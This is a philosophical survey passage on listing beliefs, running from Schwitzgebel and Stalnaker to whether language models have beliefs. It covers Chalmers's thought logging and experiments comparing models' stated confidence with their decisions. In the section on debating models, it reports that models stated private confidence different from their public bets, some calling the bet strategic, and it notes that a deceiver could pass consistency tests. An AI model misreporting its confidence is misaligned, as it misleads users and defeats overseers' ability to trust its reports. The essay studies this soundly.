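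A list of sentences can include Ruth's fear, because she can say "I am afraid of the dog". That sentence just doesn't fit the form "S A that P". A compiler who insisted on the form could write "Ruth believes that she is afraid of the dog", but this would record a different state. Ruth could have the belief without the fear, or the reverse, and they affect her behavior differently, since the belief leads her to say that she is afraid and the fear makes her cross the street.

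### Neither yes nor no

Sometimes both the proposition and the attitude are clear enough, but it is unclear whether the person has that attitude. Schwitzgebel describes someone who gets an email saying a bridge will be closed, but still drives towards it and remembers the email only as he approaches. If a passenger had asked him on the way, he would have said the bridge was closed, but he was driving as if it were open. Schwitzgebel thinks neither "he believed it was closed" nor "he did not believe it was closed" is right.

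A credence of 0.5 would not describe the driver either, because someone who thought the bridge was as likely to be closed as open would have checked or taken another road. Schwitzgebel compares believing to having a personality trait. A person who believes that a bridge is closed typically says so, avoids it, and would be surprised to see cars on it. Someone can fit this profile in some respects and not others, just as a person can be brave at sea and timid at parties.

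People who think that beliefs are stored representations can answer that the driver did believe the bridge was closed, because he had the information all along and only failed to retrieve it. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, sets out Schwitzgebel's objection that such views force a yes or no answer about whether someone believes something, even when neither is right. The objection is more convincing when someone forgets an old acquaintance's name over several years. There seems to be no day on which the belief disappears, though a defender of stored representations can say that the name becomes steadily harder to retrieve.

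Ruth might also feel a few drops of water and not know whether to call it rain, an example Moore mentions. She is unsure what counts as rain, though she may be sure about the drops. The driver has no doubt about what "closed" means. A list that either marks each proposition "believed" or omits it would misdescribe the driver, but two or three ordinary sentences would describe him well enough.

### Sets of possible situations

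Lewis and Robert Stalnaker described the content of thought without relying on sentences. They took a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. To believe a proposition is to rule out the worlds where it is false. In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker tied belief to action. Roughly, people believe a proposition if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if it and their other beliefs were true. A dog barking up a tree can meet this condition for believing that a squirrel is there, even if it has no sentence to express that belief.

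Suppose Ruth is interested only in whether it will rain, whether the bus will be late and whether the shop will be open. There are eight possible combinations of answers. If she believes that it will rain, she rules out the four without rain. If she also believes that the bus will be late if it rains, she rules out two more, leaving two.

One compiler might record two beliefs, "It will rain" and "If it rains, the bus will be late." Another might record "It will rain" and "The bus will be late." A third might record the single sentence "It will rain and the bus will be late." All three lists leave open the same two combinations, so on this view they describe the same beliefs equally well, and there is no further fact about how many beliefs she has or which list is right.

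This approach handles several of the earlier cases well. A map rules out possibilities just as sentences do, and moving the mountain on the map replaces one set of possibilities with another in a single step. The exact grey that Ruth saw corresponds to the worlds in which the sky is that grey, whether or not anyone has a word for it. For self-locating beliefs, Lewis replaced possible worlds with possible individuals. The content of "I am making a mess" is then the set of all possible individuals who are making a mess, and a believer is right if he belongs to that set. The approach doesn't account for Ruth's love for her brother unless someone can first analyse love in terms of beliefs and desires.

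This defense of the list claim keeps the propositions but gives up the list of sentences. Camp sets the possible-worlds theory aside for a related reason. As Grzankowski and Montague explain, pictures and graphs also divide up the possibilities, so the theory would make nearly every representation propositional, leaving little to argue about.

In Ruth's example, every such set can be described by some sentence, since eight combinations form only 256 sets (2⁸). But a mountain peak could be at any point along a line, and there are more points on a line than there are finite strings of letters, so most points have no description of their own. Even the expressible list would therefore fail if anyone had infinitely precise beliefs about mountains, though a brain or computer with a finite memory seems unlikely to have them.

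Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about what gives a mental state its content. Lewis's account starts from what is inside the believer, and Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls it the most explicit and well-developed account of that kind he knows. Stalnaker gave more weight to how the believer's states are connected to the world.

Both faced a problem with mathematics. The equations 2 + 2 = 4 and 123 + 456 = 579 are both true in every possible world, so they express the same proposition. Without some repair, the theory implies that Ruth has always believed that 245 and 382 make 627. Lewis admitted that believing one equation is not the same as believing another. He put the problem aside and said readers could suppose he was discussing imaginary, perfectly rational creatures.

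On this theory, people also have beliefs they could never have put into words. In Stalnaker's example, William III believed in 1700 that England could avoid a war with France. Every situation without a war is a situation without a nuclear war, so the theory suggests that he also believed England could avoid a nuclear war. He had no concept of a nuclear weapon, so no amount of questioning would have led him to state this belief.

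Stalnaker answered the problem about arithmetic by saying that someone who cannot do a sum is ignorant of what the sentence expresses. The same answer would also apply to Carroll's Tortoise. On this view, anyone who believes A and B has already ruled out every situation in which Z is false, so the Tortoise already believes Z. At most, he fails to see that the sentence marked Z expresses something he believes. A full description of the Tortoise therefore has to mention the sentence as well as the situations he has ruled out, because someone who did see the connection would have ruled out the same situations but would accept Z.

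## Whether language models have beliefs, and the proposal to log them (2022 to 2026)

If Stalnaker is right, a dog can have a belief without being able to state it. Some philosophers suspect that language models, by contrast, produce sentences without having any beliefs. If so, a list of a model's beliefs would be empty, no matter how many questions the model had answered.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that people should not describe current language models as having beliefs or knowledge. One common reason for such doubts is that developers train models to predict the next word, not to say what is true. Chalmers replies that later training rewards true answers, and that predicting text well may require mostly true beliefs about the world.

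Another reason is instability. Shanahan and others have pointed out that slightly rewording a question can lead a model to behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

### The bat in the window

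Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences have no meaning. They imagine a woman called Sita who sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes that she means a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because Sita intended it to, although her listeners had good reason to think she meant a cricket bat.

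They extend this to all words. Any string of marks could mean countless things in different possible languages, so a speaker needs intentions, and beliefs about meaning, to give it a particular one. These intentions and beliefs can be implicit. A child who says "bat" without ever having thought about meaning still has a concept of the animal, and that concept explains why she uses the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even implicit intentions of this kind. A model's software splits text into fragments, often smaller than words, and replaces each with a number, so both kinds of bat get the same number. The same type of network can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and they see no way for it to register which of these its numbers stand for. They think that if a model has implicit beliefs, they are about which fragments tend to occur together. Readers supply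 the meaning, as they would if an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like Sita's sentence.

The point about numbers is weak. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that only the first set of numbers for a word is independent of its context. Each layer then adds information from earlier words in the text, so the activations for "bat" can differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that activations are also open to many interpretations, but the same is true of the firing of Sita's neurons.

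Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. Suppose a community wrote exactly the texts that English speakers write, but meant quite different things by them. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs, so what its words mean can't depend on its weights alone. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen would agree, and say that the meaning also depends on the history of the words. Someone whose only belief about Peano is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which he didn't, still refers to Peano, because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that she must also intend to use the name as those people did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. The dispute is therefore about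 whether a model can have even this slight intention.

If none of a language model's outputs can state a proposition, its stated list is empty, but its expressible list might not be. For example, a person who reads French aloud without understanding it still has many beliefs, and an observer could record them even if she meant nothing by the French sentences.

### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether a model's text could get its meaning from the human writing it was trained on, just as a photocopied page about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare even though the photocopier has no intentions. They think this can work even for new sentences. A simple program that swaps names in existing sentences might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the name and the structure come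 from sentences that people wrote.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe their life. It produced "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training data had used it for him. A model could also draw a new picture with typed characters and name its parts, which did not exist until it drew them.

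These names may get their reference from the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers in training, its makers, the user or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such ratings could do the task too. The makers might have built the model only to measure how probable sentences are, and the prompt might have come from a random generator instead of a user. They find the reader the most promising candidate, but theories that let readers create meaning tend to count too many things as meaningful. For example, if frogs evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only before wet weather, listeners could learn something from it, but the frogs would not be speaking English.

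The problem disappears if the model has beliefs and intentions, since it can then intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, as a novelist might. An interpretationist can easily accept that the model has them if attributing beliefs explains its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald require the explanation to be reasonably accurate, cover many situations, and be easy to use. When a model reads that Lu is a professor of French history and then produces text about Lu's students, office hours and ability to read French, the explanation "it believes that Lu is a professor" is easier to use than one based on billions of weights.

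Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the case is some evidence that language models have beliefs, which seems right. It will not persuade anyone who thinks that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody until a reader works out the puzzle, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for that response.

### Many beliefs and one desire

Cappelen and Dever, the critics of Perry's claims about "I", published a full defence of AI cognition in 2025. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, they argue directly that models have beliefs and desires because models can answer questions and make suggestions. Whether this argument works depends on what counts as answering. A printed list of frequently asked questions answers them in one sense, but it has no beliefs. If answering means trying to tell someone what they want to know, it requires beliefs and desires, but a sceptic will deny that models do it.

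Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, does deny it, although he credits models with millions of beliefs. He tested ChatGPT on the claim that Balzac was married in Berditchev, a sentence that Dennett remembered from Chekhov without believing it. Frankish asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and which town an admirer of Balzac called Sally should visit to see where her favourite author married. The answers were consistent with one another. He thinks nobody could have predicted them without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berditchev. In another trial, however, the model placed the wedding in Paris.

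For desires, Dennett's method is to attribute those that a system ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish sees no need that a model could satisfy by informing or warning anybody. He therefore attributes a single basic desire to it, which is to play what he calls the chat game. In this game the player receives text and must produce a reply that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear by human standards. A user can change the rules by asking for fiction or verse. On this account, ChatGPT produced the sentence about Berditchev because it was a good move in the game, much as a chess computer moves a bishop.

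Frankish also considers whether the model's beliefs are about sentences rather than about Balzac, so that it believes only that "Balzac was married in Berditchev" is a good thing to output. He suspects that both interpretations predict the same behaviour and differ only in notation. If so, two people listing a model's beliefs could disagree about every entry without either being wrong.

Frankish's single desire, to play the game well, looks less adequate for the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, models that can edit files and run programs. Goldstein and Levinstein note that these agents break a large task into parts, write code, test it, and try again when a plan fails. "It wants the tests to pass" is more useful than "it wants to chat" for predicting an agent's next step. Frankish could treat passing the tests as a means to playing the game well, but the list of goals would still need an entry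 for it.

Goldstein and Levinstein themselves divide the question in two. They think there is strong evidence that models have internal representations of the world, and they check this against five conditions from different theories:

- The model's activations carry information about the world. For example, researchers can work out the position of the pieces from the activations of a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello.
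- The activations affect what the model does.
- The model reasons with them in roughly the ways people expect of beliefs.
- Their structure mirrors what they represent, as when similar colours have similar representations.
- Training selected them because they were useful, somewhat as evolution selects traits.

The evidence is mixed even for the Othello model, which some researchers think chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. The conditions for having beliefs can also be met to different degrees, so a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of them a little.

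Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models also have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires. An agent's goals come from its user's instructions, and a typical agent begins each session with no memory of the last. Its behavior may reflect a patchwork of influences from training and prompts rather than a coherent set of desires.

### Attitudes without minds

Chalmers wants to interpret AI systems without waiting for philosophers to settle whether they have beliefs. He suggests attributing *generalized propositional attitudes*, which include states that work somewhat like beliefs and desires but do not require a mind. On this view, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. The contents of these attitudes can be generalized too, so a mouse's mental map counts even if it has no sentence-like parts.

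This avoids Searle's objection, since nobody has to claim that a thermostat understands anything, but not Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, because even a generalized attitude needs a content. Frankish recounts that Dennett was more cautious about thermostats for a related reason: a thermostat can't distinguish rooms and temperatures from other things it might be regulating, so at most it believes that the something is too something. By that standard, Chalmers's entry about 60 degrees is too specific.

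### A log of a chess move

Chalmers's main proposal is *thought logging*, the modern project that comes closest to the list claim. A thought logger is a second system that takes in facts about an AI system's computation, such as its weights and activations, and perhaps facts about its environment. It outputs a list of the AI system's current and continuing propositional attitudes. Developers have nearly complete knowledge of what a model computes, whereas nobody has the complete physical knowledge of a real person that Lewis imagined having of Karl.

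Chalmers gives a very simple log as an illustration. Its four lines record:

- a goal, to win the current game of chess
- a judgment, with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to the square f8 will win it
- a second goal, to make that move
- an action, the move itself.

The first line identifies the attitude as a goal and gives its content, which Chalmers words as "I win this game of chess". The words "I" and "this game" matter because a goal that somebody should win some game would not explain the move. The second line records an occurrent belief, which the system holds with 80% confidence. The third line records a new goal, adopted as a means to the first. The last line records an action, which is not an attitude.

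Nothing in the log takes the system from the second line to the third. Adding "If a move will probably win, I should make it" would not help, because the system would need another rule to apply that one, and so on without end, as in Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. The log also doesn't show whether the system considered a better move. Chalmers suggests two extensions that would supply some of this missing information. *Reason logging* would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped to produce it, and *mechanism logging* would identify the parts of the system responsible. If Inspector Clouseau were a machine, reason logging might reveal whether he used his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train, provided there is a fact about which one he used.

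Writing such a log requires a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers describes two main ideas. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, so activity that reliably occurs when there are cats in the input represents cats. The other is that content depends on use, so the activity represents cats if increasing it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. The first idea works better for perception and the second for abstract concepts such as democracy, though the second often leaves several interpretations open. Nobody has a complete theory, and Chalmers expects the program to take decades.

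### What the log would leave out

A system that believes a proposition p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which would give it infinitely many beliefs. For example, if it believes that Paris is the capital of France, it also believes that Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers accepts that this would make a full log impossible, and he suggests three ways to shorten it.

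The logger could record only occurrent attitudes. This would make the log finite, but it would omit nearly everything the system believes, as with Ruth at her meeting. It would also have missed the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early, which was the most useful thing to know about the program but was never an active judgment.

The logger could instead record only the most significant attitudes, but someone would then have to decide which ones are significant, which is the problem Bar-Hillel raised about McCarthy's program. A goal that a system would act on only in rare circumstances could look trivial until those circumstances arose.

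The third option is to let people search for attitudes that meet some criterion. This seems the most promising, because a query can find any one of infinitely many beliefs without anyone listing them all. It resembles the ideal questioning behind the elicitable list, except that the analyst searches the system's computation and so does not depend on the system's honesty. But a search finds only what its criterion covers. No search can settle whether a conclusion the system could easily draw is already one of its beliefs, so the analyst has to decide that. Search may also be limited because a system's attitudes might sometimes depend on whether some computation eventually stops, and no general procedure can determine that for arbitrary programs.

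Chalmers admits that his new notation, for contents that fit neither our language nor the system's, might capture them imperfectly. If the inventor of a new symbol can define it in English, then English could express the content after all. Otherwise, readers will have to learn the symbol from examples, and until they do, a log entry that uses it will only label a content they can't understand.

Perception raises a similar difficulty. Chalmers thinks a log of visual experience might have to either give the reader the experience of redness or use a mathematical specification that is not fully rich. The mathematical specification is more practical for a machine, and may be enough to predict which objects the machine will sort together.

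The contents of some attitudes may also depend on what is outside the system. In an example of Hilary Putnam's, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Someone there who is otherwise just like Ruth has beliefs about XYZ where Ruth has beliefs about water. By the same reasoning, two identical programs in different surroundings might have different beliefs, but a logger that examined only their computations would give both the same entries.

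Chalmers would either supply the logger with facts about the environment or record only the part of the content that the two programs share. He also suggests replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which would usually lose little. This works well for Ruth, but it is less clear where "here" is for a program that runs in a data centre and exchanges text with people all over the world.

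### Whose beliefs the log records

Lewis had one person to interpret, Karl, but "a language model" could refer to several things. Frankish mentions the abstract model (such as GPT-4), a copy of it running on a particular server, and the short-lived activity of a single chat. He rejects the abstract model because abstract things don't cause anything. He assumes the running copy is meant, though he allows that there may be a case for the activity of a single chat.

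Goldstein and Levinstein take the third option seriously as a reply to the problem of instability. If a user asks for poetry one day and chess the next, perhaps two agents have existed, and the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Behaviour that would look erratic if it came from a single agent could then be coherent. On this view, however, an enduring goal can't appear in the log of a ten-minute conversation unless every new conversation starts with that goal.

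The weights last longer, but they may not be able to hold beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton argued in 2018 that someone who can't change a view in response to strong evidence doesn't believe it. New information in a conversation changes a model's activations but not its weights. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that on Helton's view a model could therefore have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones. The weights would still store something that guides the model's answers, but Chalmers could log it only as a generalized attitude.

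When a model role-plays, a log could record the beliefs of the character or those of the player. Suppose a user asks a model to play a sailor who thinks the earth is flat, and the model gives a speech about the danger of falling off the edge. A log of the character's beliefs would include "The earth is flat." If Frankish is right, a log of the player's beliefs should instead say that this is a suitable thing for the sailor to say, because the user has changed the rules to allow fiction. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the related possibility that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its varying statements don't express its beliefs.

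Chalmers suggests that a model whose answers depend on the prompt may have no stable belief, and compares this to Schwitzgebel's in-between cases. That is plausible if rewording a question about an obscure battle changes the date the model gives. But it doesn't fit the sailor example well if the model gives the correct shape of the earth as soon as the user ends the game.

What counts as evidence against a log entry also depends on what the log treats as the believer. A contradictory answer in another conversation does not show that an entry is wrong if the log describes only a single conversation. If the log describes the model's weights, both answers count as evidence, and someone has to decide which of them, if either, came from a character the model was playing.

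## Whether what a model says predicts what it does (2025 and 2026)

When a model gives contradictory answers, an interpretationist asks which of them, if any, helps to predict what it does. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tried to find out. They ask a model how likely something is, separately give it a choice that depends on that likelihood, and compare its answer with its choice.

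### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran what is probably the most thorough test so far. They gave three kinds of problem to nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and judges which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

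There were 500 cases of each kind and 16 questions about each case. For a patient, the questions were these:

- Three ask how likely the disease is. The model answers one with a number, one by choosing among five ranges, and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
- One simply asks whether to screen the patient.
- Four tell the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%.
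- Four offer a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.
- Four ask whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as costly as screening a healthy one.

The last twelve questions are four choices, each in three wordings. If the patient has the disease with probability p, the bet at 4 to 1 wins four points with probability p and loses one point with probability 1 − p, so on average it gains 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1. This is positive when p is above 20%. A bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when p is above 1/(r + 1), which is 33.3% for a bet at 2 to 1. A model that states 30% should therefore take the bet at 4 to 1, which gains half a point on average, and refuse the one at 2 to 1, which loses a tenth of a point. It should also screen the patient if the threshold is 20% but not if it is 33.3%.

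### One hidden number

A single answer may be a poor guide to what a model believes, just as a person who says "30%" might have said "25%" a minute later. Smolin and Wilder therefore don't equate the belief with any one answer. They assume that for each case the model has a hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, and they require this one number to account for all 16 answers. The probability that the model states may vary from one occasion to the next, but it must average z. For each yes/no choice they use the formula

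logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

The choice a is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability that the model chooses yes when its degree of belief is z. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. The number α reflects how ready the model is to choose yes on this question, and β how sharply its choice depends on its belief. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a stronger belief that the patient is ill cannot make the model less likely to screen. The model is equally likely to choose yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β.

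Suppose a model's tipping points are correct, at 20% for the bet at 4 to 1 and 33.3% for the one at 2 to 1, and β is 5 for both. Then α is about 6.9 for the first bet and 3.5 for the second. If the model's degree of belief is 30%, it takes the first bet about 94% of the time and the second about 32% of the time. If β were 20, it would almost always take the first bet and would take the second only about 4% of the time. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come closer to this sharper pattern.

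These restrictions make the test informative. Without them, one number could account for any behaviour, because its first sixteen digits could encode the sixteen answers.

### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each question from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they worked out z from the model's three answers about likelihood to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the three answers from the decisions. They measured success by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

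The capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Less capable models scored much lower, and predictions generally improved with a model's overall ability. Smolin and Wilder left out any case where one of a model's answers was not in a usable format. This removed over a third of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases, so the results may slightly overstate the weaker models' scores. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

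In a harder test, the formula had to predict answers to a wording it had not been fitted to, such as bets after being fitted to thresholds and costs. It also had to predict answers about one kind of problem after being fitted to the other two. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the others. The probability of disease at which the weaker models switched to yes also depended on the wording, and was often higher when the choice was a bet. It varied little with the wording for the strongest models.

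For the best models, asking for a single probability can largely replace asking 16 questions to find out one belief. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. It was a worse summary for the weak models, whose choices were less coherent.

Smolin and Wilder also examined how much a model's belief depends on the reasoning it happens to write. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases of each kind, and were asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities a model stated for the same case was associated with which piece of reasoning it had written. Decisions were easier to predict from answers that followed the same reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning still helped.

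This suggests that the beliefs on a list can be attributed in part to both the lasting weights and the single conversation, the two possible believers that Goldstein and Levinstein considered. The weights make a model's estimates for a patient broadly similar from one conversation to the next. But if one conversation arrives at 20% and another at 35%, a log with only one figure for the model will predict the choices in at least one of them less well than a log with a figure for each conversation.

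### What a good prediction supports

These results support the list claim for a chosen yes/no question and a capable model. The model can itself state the entry "believes to degree 0.3 that this patient has kidney disease", and this entry predicts which bets the model accepts and whether it recommends screening. This is good evidence that what a model says is related to what else it does.

Smolin and Wilder chose the propositions in advance, and all 16 questions about a case depend on the same one, so their questions do not test whether a list is complete. A model could get a perfect score and still have other beliefs that no question tested. The prompts also mention the costs or payoffs that matter, so the model does not have to work out which of its beliefs are relevant, which Bar-Hillel thought McCarthy's program would have to do.

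Every prompt also asked the model to give its reasoning before its answer. A model told to screen above 20% could write out an estimate, compare it with 20%, and choose accordingly. Its consistency might then come from making a similar estimate each time, without any lasting state that the estimates express. An interpretationist would still call this a belief, while someone who thinks beliefs are stored representations would want evidence from inside the model. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

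### Betting against a stated forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less agreement between what models state and what they do. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a preliminary test, they described a betting market that put the chance of a fair coin landing heads at only 25%. A model with $100 would maximise its expected winnings by betting it all on heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models did this, and only one model, Gemma 2 9B, ever chose the wrong side.

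They then used real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They first measured each model's confidence in each outcome, then told it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model's bets matched its own forecasts more than 79% of the time in any version of the test. Several strong models, including the GPT models, bet against their own forecasts more often than not.

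The models saw the market's probability only when they came to bet. Adjusting their estimates towards it could explain why some bets were small, but not why some were on the wrong side. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and then learns that the market probability is 40% may sensibly lower her estimate to 50%, but she should still bet on the event, only less heavily, because 50% is higher than 40%. Some of the wrong-side bets may come from the familiar mistake of betting on an event because it is likely, without comparing its probability with the market's. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it if the market probability is 80%, but it might bet on the event simply because it is more likely than not. The coin test would not reveal this mistake, since neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

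However, each model mostly bet on the same sides whether Pal and colleagues told it to maximise its money or to be more cautious. Someone who saw only the bets could credit the model with fairly steady beliefs, but those beliefs would often differ from the ones it had stated.

Two further experiments gave milder results. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They generally searched more when they were less confident, but the connection was only moderate, and Mistral Small's stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether it searched. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should back down more readily when it is less confident, and most models did so to some extent. GPT-4o and its smaller version were the most consistent, while the Gemini models were no more consistent than much smaller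 models.

The researchers also asked some of the models to state their confidence at the end of their first answer, before the user challenged it. This raised consistency, on a scale from −1 to +1, by 0.19 when they measured confidence by how often a model repeated an answer, but by only 0.01 when they measured it from the probabilities of single words. If the larger effect is real, stating a belief may help it guide what a model does next. That would be a problem for the elicitable list, because the questioning would change what it is meant to reveal.

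Pal and colleagues suggest two explanations for the mismatches and suspect that both are partly right. The usual ways of measuring confidence may miss whatever guides a model's choices, in which case the list has a wrong entry that a better question might correct. Or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure, and then no question could produce a correct entry.

### Why the results differ

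Smolin and Wilder tested some newer models, and in their data more capable models were more coherent. This probably explains part of the difference, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its time, still did poorly on some of the earlier tests. Pal and colleagues found only a moderate connection between how well a model did a task and how consistently it acted on its confidence. They found a weaker connection with calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

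The two groups also counted different things as success. Smolin and Wilder's main test allowed each model to have its own tipping points. A model that took the bet at 4 to 1 only when it thought disease was more than 50% likely would refuse many good bets, but its stated probabilities would still predict its choices perfectly. Pal and colleagues would count those refusals as mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5.6 Terra's tipping points were close to where they should have been. It may matter more that Smolin and Wilder tested only one-off decisions, with no user pushing back and no tools to call.

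Other experiments also gave mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts that they might fail to complete. All of them were overconfident, but their decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the decisions were less rational. The models' stated confidence was often informative, but they mostly kept answering even when the penalties for wrong answers were high. For example, if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses ten, a model that is 80% sure should decline to answer, because answering loses 1.2 points on average.

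Sometimes a model also states two different degrees of confidence. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) compared the confidence that debating models stated in their private reasoning with the confidence they expressed publicly. When the models had to bet publicly on winning, the two differed in about a fifth of the cases where the private reasoning gave a number. In some of these cases, the model explicitly described its bet as strategic in its reasoning. A list of the model's statements would include both numbers, and someone would have to decide which one expressed its belief.

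A model can act on a belief that is wrong. In *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), one model played a game with hidden information and stated its beliefs separately from its moves. When it captured a piece with high stated confidence, it was right about the hidden facts in only 1 of 62 cases.

### What a diagnosis gives away

All such comparisons are difficult because nobody knows exactly what a model wants. A doctor who dreads missing a disease may treat a patient when its probability is 10%, while a colleague who is more cautious about treatment may wait for 60%, without either contradicting her own estimate. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for signs of inconsistency that don't depend on the model's preferences.

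Suppose a model says that each of a hundred patients has a 30% chance of having a disease, and in separate conversations it diagnoses forty of them with that disease. If the 30% reflects all the relevant information the model found in their records, those forty should be no more likely to be ill than the other sixty. If twenty of the forty are ill but only ten of the sixty are, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probabilities left out.

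Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on diagnosing heart disease and diabetes, and on two sets of pediatric cases. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choices contained some information about who was ill that its stated probabilities did not, though usually only a little. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of about 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and about 15% for Llama.

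They also checked whether the models were more likely to diagnose a disease when they stated a higher probability of it. The models clearly were in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly were not in one, Llama's diagnoses of children with fever. In the other six, the choices might not have changed with the stated probability.

Some of the extra information could come from the random variation that Smolin and Wilder measured, rather than from knowledge the models left unstated. If a model reasons afresh in each conversation, its stated probability and its diagnosis come from two separate attempts at the same problem, and two attempts usually contain more information than one, even if the model is candid in both. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. When they used all 16 answers to estimate each model's degree of belief, the choices of the most capable models added very little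 information about the truth.

Passing these tests would not prove that a model believes what it states. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model could pass the first by choosing at random and stating random numbers, and that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass both. They also found that a model's probabilities can guide its choices even when they contradict one another, so each entry in a list of them could be useful even if the list is inconsistent. For example, if a model estimates that half of a group of patients exercise, and that the risk of diabetes is 10% for those who do and 30% for those who don't, its estimate for the whole group should be 20%. The models broke this rule by a substantially larger margin than a simple statistical program, and the ones that did well on the other tests did not necessarily do better on this one.

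### Defining a rhyme and failing to rhyme

The tests so far concern belief in a single fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. But understanding a concept requires applying it correctly in any number of new cases. Ryle's chess player could recite every maxim and still play badly, and Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for the same failure in models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to the villages that Potemkin supposedly built as empty façades.

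In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It is then asked to complete a four-line poem in that scheme whose first line ends in "out", but it ends the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly says no.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few good questions will expose this. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a "keystone" if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. A model might misunderstand the concept in some other way and still answer them all correctly. Its high score would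 then not show that it understands the concept, as the same score would for a person.

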